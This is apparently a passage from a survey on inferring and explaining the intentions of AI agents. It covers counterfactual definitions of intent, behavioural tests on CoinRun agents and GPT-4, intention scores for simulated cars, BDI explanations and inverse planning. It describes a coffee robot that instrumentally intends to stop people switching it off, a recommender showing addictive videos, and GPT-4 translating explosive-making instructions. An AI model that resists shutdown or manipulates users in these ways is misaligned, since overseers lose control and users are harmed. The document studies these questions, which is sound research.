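Showing each user the videos they preferred would also have earned the video program 1. The addictive policy is no better than that one, so no outcome has to be guaranteed to make the two equal. The goal of getting people to watch therefore explains why the program showed addictive videos rather than only comedies, but not why it showed them rather than the videos each user preferred.

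Which outcomes an agent intended depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which the action is compared. A contrastive explanation should work this way, with the reference set as the foil. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner worry that a free choice of reference set may look ad hoc. This freedom seems to be an advantage for explaining actions, provided the modeller takes the alternatives from the question being asked.

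The choice of variables is a bigger problem. Consider a student who studies for an exam because good grades are worth 10 units of utility to her and will get her a job, also worth 10. Studying lowers her utility by 1. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would also get the job and would not need to study. The smallest set of outcomes that would remove her motive if guaranteed contains only the grades, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job, although it is half of what she gains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the job count as intended by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Ward's definition has the same minimality requirement, so it needs the same change.

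In a version of the trolley problem, the verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five other people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for an agent who cannot even imagine hitting him without killing him. This is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on which events the agent can imagine separately, and an outside observer may not know that.

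### Causes, paths and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome, guaranteeing that outcome would change nothing, so the minimality condition would exclude it from the intended outcomes.

The argument in fact shows that the outcome would not have happened without the decision, which is a stricter condition than actual causation. Suppose Suzy knows that Billy's stone will break the bottle if hers does not. Her throw is an actual cause of the breakage, but by Ward's definition she does not intend the bottle to break. This is defensible, though odd at first, because she has no reason to throw if she only wants a broken bottle. If she wants her own stone to break it, that is the outcome she intends.

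The theorem concerns what the decision causes. It does not show that the agent's reasons caused the decision, which was the difficulty with Davidson's climber. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better. They argue that the climber did not intend to let go, because once his nerve failed he had no alternative. This verdict is right, but the modeller must already know that the climber was not choosing in order to reach it.

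Another result uses only the model's diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. No path leads from the car to his utility, so he did not intend to destroy it, whatever the model's equations and probabilities are. Ward and colleagues also prove that for every diagram with a path from decision through outcome to utility, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities. The diagram alone cannot establish an intention, however. The dental patient's pain lies on such a path, because it lowers her utility, but she does not intend it.

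*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the same path to test for an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive over a variable if, even when it acts optimally, changing that variable alone to the value another decision would have given it would change the agent's expected utility. The patient has this incentive over her pain, because her utility would rise by 3 if her pain alone took the value it has when she stays at home. The incentive shows that a variable is worth controlling, but intention also requires that the value the variable took was a reason for the choice.

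Both notions share the path test, so an agent can intend means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready. If the robot were sure to have the beans anyway, a policy that skipped fetching them would do just as well, so it intends to get them. For the same reason, it intends to stay switched on. AI safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals and worry about them because very different final goals can require the same ones.

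### Testing for intention by changing the environment

Applying the definition so far requires knowing the agent's own causal model and utilities, both of which may be unknown for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test. The tester guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the guarantee was minimal, the agent intended the outcome.

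The two definitions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must choose an optimal policy under every possible change to the environment, and it must follow its original policy rather than the alternative only when the original earns strictly more reward. If the second assumption fails, the test can miss an intention. For example, a video program might keep showing addictive videos to users who were certain to watch anyway, because doing so didn't reduce its reward.

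Ward and colleagues apply the test to two agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. The two agents can behave the same way on ordinary levels. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. The other agent had trained with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

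Ward and colleagues also try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that makes the outcome certain. A user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

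In another case, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it begins to drop hints about a yellow fruit. It stops if the user has already mentioned a banana but continues if the user mentions an apple. When they tell it that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steers the user towards "monkey" and then moves on, as one would expect if "monkey" were an intended means. (The goal came from the prompt, and whether such a goal is the model's own is a separate question.)

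The test gives a strange result in the last case. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 does so. When the user adds "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refuses. Guaranteeing that the user has the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test it had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user mentioned the explosive C-4. In that case it resembles the man who ran over his uncle, and the test ascribes to GPT-4 an intention it did not have. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the purpose all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the original translation may have been intentional.

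Both readings point to the same weakness in the method. The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the user had the knowledge, but it also named the explosive. A control prompt could name C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, neither refusal would be evidence about what it had intended. The other GPT-4 examples need similar controls. Each is also a single conversation in which Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether the answer had changed in meaning, so the examples show how one might run the test but not how reliable it is.

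Researchers disagree about whether agents without a causal model can have intentions. Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, without training it to predict the effects of those actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions. It draws on a rival definition by Quillien and German, on which an agent intended an outcome if its attitude towards the outcome caused it. Many of these agents estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, which might count as an attitude, and the paper suggests testing for an aim by looking for something like disappointment. Quillien and German's definition is closer to Davidson's view because it requires the attitude to cause the outcome. It would also need a way to exclude cases like the climber's.

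### Side effects that the agent foresees

Ward's definition is meant to capture what lawyers call direct intent. Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that this covers what people aim at and the means they use, even if they dislike the means. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. An intended outcome can also be unlikely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ward's definition also classes both outcomes as intended.

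The law also recognises indirect or "oblique" intent, which covers some side effects. In the standard example, the owner of an aeroplane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die if it explodes. Ashton (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative amount k, so planting the bomb is worth 100 + k. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, shopping would be worth 101, and the owner would do that instead. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + k, and the owner would still plant the bomb. Under this definition, the owner therefore intended the payout but not the deaths.

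This correctly describes the owner's reasons, but few people would accept it as a defence to murder. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention required for murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in part, such a person acts "knowingly", one level below "purposely".

Under Ashton's formal definition, an agent indirectly intends a side effect if the probability of that side effect is above some threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its aim. The second alternative is needed for actions that are unlikely to succeed. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

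This definition does not mention utility, so one can apply it without knowing exactly what an agent was aiming at, which is useful for trained systems. But it is very broad. Ashton notes that under this definition, not going shopping is an indirectly intended result of planting the bomb. The law also has to make exceptions, such as for a father who throws his child from a burning house to save its life, knowing the fall will cause serious injury.

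By Ashton's definition, the dentist's patient indirectly intends her pain. Indirect intent is useful for deciding what an agent is answerable for, but it does not explain why the agent acted. The patient's pain, for example, was not her reason for going to the dentist.

### A score for intentional behaviour

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a method for investigating accidents that requires neither the agent's utilities nor its causal model. They represent the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The event under investigation, such as a collision, is a set of states.

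From any state, a program computes the probability P that the agent's policy will lead to the event. It also computes the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve, P_max and P_min. Two measures follow:

- Scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- Intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could influence the event, and the quotient measures how far it used that influence to bring the event about. If the chance of a collision is 90% under the policy most likely to cause one, 10% under the policy least likely to, and 70% under the agent's own policy, the scope of agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. Over a sequence of states, the method averages both measures, and the quotient's average gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

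In an example from Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the car's view. The researchers require a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before they draw any conclusion. Above that threshold, they treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the car intended the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because on that road it could do little to cause or prevent a collision.

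The method then generates variations on the accident, with a drier road, a bolder or more timid pedestrian, or no truck. With 20 variations added, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50, enough to find the behaviour intentional. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared this car with two others. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the method, describes how each was designed.

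| Design of the car | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The scores match the designs, and the middle score is a plausible sign of recklessness. But the test used one simulated street with three cars, and the thesis calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. It also says a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intention. The method needs an accurate model of the environment and a policy that a program can analyse, so a neural network would first have to be translated into that form.

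A more basic limitation is that the quotient measures how well a policy serves an outcome, not whether the agent chose the policy for the sake of that outcome. Suppose a patient goes to the dentist, where pain is certain, when she could have avoided it by staying at home. Her scope of agency over the pain and her quotient are therefore both 1, which by this measure is the strongest possible evidence that she intended to be hurt. A high score is compatible with either direct or indirect intent. Telling them apart requires knowing what she would have done if the pain, or the repair to her tooth, had been guaranteed anyway.

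The thesis adds a measure of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the outcome is neither very unlikely nor almost certain. This measure resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but uses the actual probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs about whether it has succeeded or still can.

That substitution matters when the agent is mistaken. Cano Córdoba imagines a self-driving car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80 and so accelerates in slow zones. Under the method, its behaviour is evidence that it intends to speed there, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that the fault is systematic and that, for other road users, the car behaves exactly as if it meant to speed. This may be enough to decide whether the manufacturer is at fault. But explaining why the car accelerated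 requires saying that it took the limit to be 80, and the method cannot represent that belief.

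## How does an agent programmed with beliefs and goals explain its own actions?

Programmers design a BDI agent to keep an explicit list of its beliefs and goals. If the self-driving car that misread speed-limit signs had been such an agent, a program explaining its behaviour could have looked up what the car believed the limit was.

### How a BDI program runs

Programmers write BDI agents in special-purpose languages, such as AgentSpeak and its descendant Jason. The agent has a belief base and a library of plans that the programmer wrote in advance. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues describe each plan in *AgentSpeaX* as a triggering event, a condition and a body of steps. In an example from *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), walking is a reasonable plan for getting somewhere if the agent believes the place is close.

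The program repeats a cycle:

1. It updates the agent's beliefs from sensor readings and messages.
2. It takes an event, such as a new belief or a new goal, and finds the plans which that event triggers.
3. It discards the plans whose conditions do not hold according to the agent's beliefs, and selects one of the rest. The selected plan becomes an intention.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention. The step may be an action, a change to the agent's beliefs or a new goal, which is itself an event and needs a plan of its own.

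Suppose the rescue drone ran a program like this, with one plan for each waypoint it could fly through to reach its destination. It can adopt a plan only if it does not believe there is a storm at that plan's waypoint. The controller's warning adds the belief that there is a storm at the waypoint on the planned route. If the drone then has to choose a plan, it can't adopt the one for that route, so it adopts the other plan, whose first step is to fly to the clear waypoint.

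In a BDI program, an agent's intentions affect which actions it can perform, because the interpreter, the software that runs the cycle, performs an action only as a step of a plan the agent has adopted. In Khan's theory, by contrast, the drone's intentions had no effect on whether it could fly anywhere.

Languages have different rules for choosing between several possible plans. Jason checks plans in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first whose condition holds. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) uses a simpler language in which each plan has a priority, and the program chooses at random between plans with equal priority. This difference matters for explanations that mention preferences.

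### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree sets out the ways in which an agent's plans can achieve a goal. The leaves are actions, each with preconditions and results. Every other node is a goal with one or more children, and a child can have a condition. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes five types of goal node:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Does every child, in any order |
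| seq | Does every child, in a fixed order |
| one | Does one child whose condition holds |
| sone | Goes through the children in a fixed order and does the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Does one child, where no two conditions can hold at once |

The usual example is an agent that wants coffee, which it can get in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. Coffee from a colleague's office is free and decent, but the colleague, Ann, has to be there. Shop coffee is good but expensive, and requires money. The top goal is a "one" node with these three options as its children.

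Each option is a "seq" node. To get kitchen coffee, the agent gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Getting a staff card is another "one" node, because the agent can use its own card or a colleague's.

### Why did you get your own card?

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, developed a general method for answering "why did you do X?" from such a tree. The answer is a set of beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are preferences between options. These are concepts that people use to explain their own choices, according to Malle. The method collects them in four steps:

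1. **Goals.** List the goals above the action in the tree, but skip any node where the agent chose between options, because the option it chose is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" says more than "I wanted coffee".
2. **Conditions that made the action possible.** List the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, and the conditions on the branches that lead to it. Leave out preconditions that an earlier step guaranteed. For instance, an agent that buys coffee need not mention being at the shop, since it had just gone there.
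3. **Conditions that excluded alternatives.** At each "one" node above the action, list the conditions that failed for the other options. At a "sone" node, list only those of options that came earlier in the order. At an "xone" node, list none, because the condition of the chosen option already rules out the others.
4. **Preferences.** At each "one" node, if another option was also possible, say that the agent preferred the one it took.

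Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. When asked why it got its own card, the agent gives six factors. The last column of the table shows which of these factors remain if the question is why it got its own card rather than a colleague's.

| Factor | Why it is in the answer | Remains? |
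|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | No |
| It believed it had its own card | The condition for getting that card | Yes |
| It believed a staff card was available | The condition for kitchen coffee | No |
| It believed Ann was not in the office | This excluded office coffee | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | It had money, so both were possible | No |

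The "desires" in these answers are goals the agent is already pursuing, so they are closer to intentions, in the sense of outcomes it acts to achieve. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) does not distinguish desires from goals because its robots immediately adopt every desire as a goal. It describes this as a common simplification.

Earlier work by Maaike Harbers and colleagues also took explanations from goal-plan trees, but used fixed patterns. A pattern might always cite the goal directly above the action, or always cite one belief that made the action possible. The coffee agent would then say only that it needed a staff card, or only that it had one of its own. These explanations are short and easy to produce, but a fixed pattern cannot adapt to what was unusual about the choice. A survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff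 and Sidorenko, 2023) found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short, and that people particularly like explanations that include preferences.

### Using the foil as a filter

An answer with six factors is long for a question about a staff card. Winikoff's 2026 extension shortens answers to contrastive questions, which ask why the agent did one thing rather than another (the foil), by using the foil to filter the full answer. It removes goals and conditions that lie above both the action and the foil in the tree, since they would explain either equally well. It also removes choices made higher up the tree than the point where the paths to the two separate. It drops the preconditions of earlier actions too, on the assumption that someone who asks about an action was not surprised by anything before it.

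The agent can get kitchen coffee with its own card or a colleague's, and the two options differ only in which card it uses. The explanation therefore leaves out everything about kitchens, offices and shops. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

The filter works less well if the paths separate early. Suppose the question is why the agent got its own card rather than going to the shop. The paths separate at the top of the tree, and by Winikoff's rules all six factors stay in the answer. Two of them, Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, have nothing to do with the shop.

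If the questioner doesn't state a foil, the method combines the answers for every foil that could have replaced the action. In the coffee example this again gives all six factors, so a questioner who wants a short answer needs to say what they expected.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five children per goal and a maximum depth of five. These settings came from a tree for a pancake-making robot that Joost Broekens, Harbers and colleagues had used. For every action in every tree, a program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same as the full answer grew. Winikoff does not give an average reduction for all the trees. The result covers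 only stated foils and does not show that the shorter answers are better.

### Do people find these explanations helpful?

To test that, Winikoff recruited people through the research-recruitment website Prolific. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses, excluding 30 with at least one failed attention check and 27 with inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They were split into three groups of about 35, which saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

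Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). Winikoff gives medians, means and p-values but no standardised effect sizes. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly. They felt they understood the system better in only one scenario (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given six tests. Ratings of the explanations' quality and amount of detail did not differ significantly.

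People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a half-cooked pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which contrasts using the spatula with flipping the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suggests that participants were not thinking of that alternative. They may have wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, which it did because the first side was ready.

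The other scenario seems to have the same problem. A drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would surely wonder why it was not guiding the rescuer. The reason is the low battery, which appears only in the full explanation.

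In these same two scenarios, however, people who saw the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.01 in both). Their median trust was also lower, but this difference was not significant. Winikoff writes in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The wording of the full explanations may also have reduced trust. In one scenario, the full explanation is repetitive, stating that the robot has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs and wants to collect everything it needs. In two drone scenarios, the full explanation mentions a task to guide a rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave out this apparent mistake,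 which could partly explain why people trusted them more.

Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was the right response. The study does not show whether explanations help people notice an agent's mistakes, which is a large part of their purpose.

### Finding where two views diverge

The spatula explanation failed because it assumed the wrong foil. Dennis and Oren's method avoids guessing the foil by using a dialogue between two parties, each with its own account of what the agent believed, which plans it had and what it did. One party would be the agent and the other, eventually, a person. The aim is to find where their accounts diverge.

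The dialogue begins with a question about why the agent did or did not do something. The agent explains an action by giving the plan that produced it, and explains a plan by giving the beliefs that met its condition. It explains a belief by giving either an observation or an earlier plan that added the belief. At each point, the other party can agree, ask for more or object, for example by saying that it has never heard of the plan, that another plan had priority or that the belief was false at the time.

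In one example, a planetary rover has reached a waypoint but has not moved on to its drilling site. A questioner asks why not, and the rover asks why it should have moved. The questioner cites a plan that applies if the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the drilling site and believes that the ground is safe. They agree that the first two conditions held but disagree about the third. The rover explains that it had recently perceived that the ground was no longer safe.

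In another example, a robot inspects some barrels when its questioner expected it to inspect a wall. The robot and the questioner have the same plans, but the questioner thinks walls have priority, whereas the robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, and that if the two parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to an observation, a plan that one of them lacks, or a difference in priorities. Many dialogues contain pointless digressions, so Dennis and Oren add a strategy of asking only about points of disagreement.

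This method can trace an action's causes further back than the tree method, which stops at the coffee agent's belief that Ann was out and doesn't show what led to that belief. It also suits people who misunderstand how an agent works. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, makes a similar point about training simulations, where learning what an agent actually believed can show trainees that they had misjudged the agent.

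So far, though, both parties in the dialogues have been software agents, and Dennis and Oren chose their published examples because they made intuitive sense. The method assumes that each party reasons correctly from its own version of the program. People forget things and draw wrong conclusions, so the method still needs testing with them.

### Are the explanations faithful?

There is good reason to consider this kind of explanation faithful, meaning that it names factors that affected the decision. The interpreter selected the plan because an event triggered it and the agent's beliefs met the plan's condition, and the explanation cites that event and those beliefs. Nobody has to infer the agent's reasons from its behaviour or rely on an account made up afterwards.

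But a tree shows what an agent's plans allow, not what happened on a particular occasion. This matters when an agent repeats itself. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that checks one location after another and picks up any rubbish it finds. It finds none at time 1, moves on, and picks some up at time 2. The explanation of the pickup includes both its belief at time 1 that there was no rubbish, which led it to move on, and its belief at time 2 that there was some. Without the times, these two beliefs would contradict each other.

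The AgentSpeaX framework explains an agent's actions using a log of what the agent believed and which plans it adopted at each moment. Its developers converted the log by hand in their case study. The framework still only partly covers plans triggered by a change of belief rather than by a goal. The developers say that missing information can make an explanation less specific or add unnecessary factors, but never makes it incorrect.

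The tree method is less reliable for preferences because it reports a preference whenever the agent took one of several possible options at a "one" node. If the robot with the barrels chose at random between two equally ranked tasks, the method would still falsely report that it preferred inspecting barrels to inspecting walls. AgentSpeaX avoids this by requiring evidence in the log that a preference determined the choice. In Jason, where the order of the plans determines the choice, AgentSpeaX reports a preference only if there is separate information about one.

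An explanation may also cite a condition that excluded an alternative but made no difference to the choice. The coffee agent mentions that Ann was out, but the method does not check whether the agent would have chosen office coffee if Ann had been in. If the agent prefers kitchen coffee, Ann's absence made no difference. This cannot happen when an agent takes the first possible option in a fixed order, because it would have taken any earlier option whose condition held.

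Even a fully faithful explanation is limited to what the programmer wrote. The agent can report that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, but it can explain why only if the programmer has also recorded the values behind the preference, such as saving money.

### What changes when parts of the agent are learned?

Many newer agents replace some of the hand-written parts with machine learning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers on such agents, 50 of which used large language models. Its definition includes systems whose designers never called them BDI agents if, for example, a written memory serves as a belief base.

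How much this harms explanation depends on which part is learned. Some agents use a neural network only to recognise objects and pass the results to an ordinary belief base. Such an agent can still explain that it stopped because it believed there was a person ahead, but if asked why it believed this, it can only cite the network's output. Agiollo and Omicini warn that such networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and suggest recording their outputs as probabilities rather than plain facts.

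An agent can explain less about its actions when a language model writes its plans, as in most of the planning systems in the survey. A hand-written plan has a condition that the interpreter checks, and the plan library contains the alternatives that the interpreter rejected. A plan that a model writes as ordinary text may have neither, which leaves the agent with no excluded options or preferences to report. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues also warn that generated plans can be harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure. A user can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what produced the plan.

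The hardest case is an agent whose beliefs and intentions exist only in the numerical parameters or internal activity of a network, where the explanation algorithm cannot look them up. Agiollo and Omicini point out that nobody can validate what such an agent intends.

Verification also becomes harder. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) uses the BDI language GWENDOLEN because a model checker, a program that searches through the possible runs of another program, can verify agents written in it. Agiollo and Omicini find that plans in ordinary text are difficult to verify, and that few systems generate plans in a formal language. Generating plans this way would restore much of what the explanation algorithm requires, if the plans had explicit conditions and the interpreter still chose between them.

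Another option is to use the language model only for conversation. The ChatBDI system uses a language model to let people talk to a BDI agent in ordinary language. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues plan to connect ChatBDI to AgentSpeaX, so that the model would only put into words reasons taken from the agent's log. The model could still misstate a reason, but someone could check its wording against the log.

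## Can beliefs and goals be inferred for a system that was not programmed with them?

A BDI agent's log can record which beliefs and plans produced an action. Language models and other systems that learned their behaviour from data have no such log, so explaining their actions by beliefs and goals requires inferring these from their behaviour, their internal activity or both.

### Planning in reverse

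The usual way to infer them from behaviour is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed as a model of how people understand one another. It starts from a model of how an agent with given beliefs and goals would act, and runs that model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

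The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how probable that goal and belief were before the agent did anything. The second is how probable its actions would be if it had them. To calculate the second factor, researchers usually assume that the agent is nearly rational:

P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), an action's cost is the cost of the best plan that begins with it, starting from the state the agent believes it is in. The agent chooses at random when the parameter β is zero, and almost always chooses the action with the lowest cost when β is high.

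Suppose a drone with unknown software comes to a fork. It is equally likely to be going to a hospital or a depot. The hospital is 4 minutes away by the western route and 6 by the eastern one, and for the depot these times are reversed. There is a 20% chance that the drone believes there is a storm in the west, in which case it expects the western route to take 4 minutes longer. Let β be 1 per minute.

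The drone turns east. If it were going to the hospital and did not believe in a storm, it would do this with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.12. Multiplying this by the combination's prior probability of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.048. The weights of all four combinations of goal and belief add up to 0.588, so this combination now has a probability of 8%. Later, the drone takes a branch that shortens the trip by 4 minutes if it is going to the hospital and lengthens it by 4 minutes if it is going to the depot.

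| Goal and belief | At the start | After it turns east | After it takes the hospital branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, no belief in a storm | 40% | 8% | 33% |
| Hospital, belief in a storm | 10% | 15% | 61% |
| Depot, no belief in a storm | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| Depot, belief in a storm | 10% | 17% | 1% |

After the first turn, the depot looks like the goal. The second turn makes the hospital far more likely, and a belief that there is a storm would explain why the drone took the long way round. But this explanation's probability depends on β. An observer who thinks the drone is careless, and sets β to 0.25, assigns a 45% probability that it went to the hospital by a bad route for no reason, and only 19% that it was avoiding a storm.

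The method can infer an agent's goal even when the agent backtracks or fails. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) does this by modelling an agent that replans as it goes and may plan badly. The method also applies to characters that have no goals, like the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses it to animate such characters, by choosing movements from which a viewer would infer that one character is helping another.

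### Goals or bad planning?

A closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an agent's reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is for the agent in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine this function. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees at most the policy. But for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could produce π whatever R is. The agent's behaviour therefore does not rule out any goal without an assumption about how well the agent plans.

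Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The more surprising result is that this does not help here. Consider four descriptions of a drone that always flies to the hospital by the shortest route:

| How it plans | What it wants |
|---|---|
| It picks the best action for its goal | To get to the hospital quickly |
| It picks the worst action for its goal | To avoid getting to the hospital quickly |
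| It takes whatever action is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what it does |
| It follows a fixed policy regardless of its goal | Nothing |

The second description reverses both the goal and the planner, so the two changes cancel out. It is about as simple as the first, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that generates the description. The last two may be even simpler, because they contain little beyond the policy.

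Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible description of a person is more complicated than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what these people wanted would have to state how strong this bias was for each product. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed description does not depend on it.

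More observation doesn't necessarily help either, because all four descriptions give the same policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares such descriptions to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Any of the descriptions can be used to predict the drone's flight. Explaining the flight or helping the drone requires choosing between them, because "it wanted to get there" and "it wanted to stay away and plans terribly" are incompatible reasons.

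### What an observer has to assume

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation cannot supply these. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

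Near-rationality, as in the drone example, is one of them. It excludes a planner that always does the worst thing. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adopts it as a widely used assumption that allows for unsystematic mistakes. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because the method treats them as preferences. For example, if a man forgets his umbrella every rainy morning, the method would infer that he likes getting wet. Some researchers therefore model particular flaws, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the agent's preferences.

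Limiting what the agent might believe also helps. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, so only the observer is uncertain. But this assumption rules out explaining an action by a false belief.

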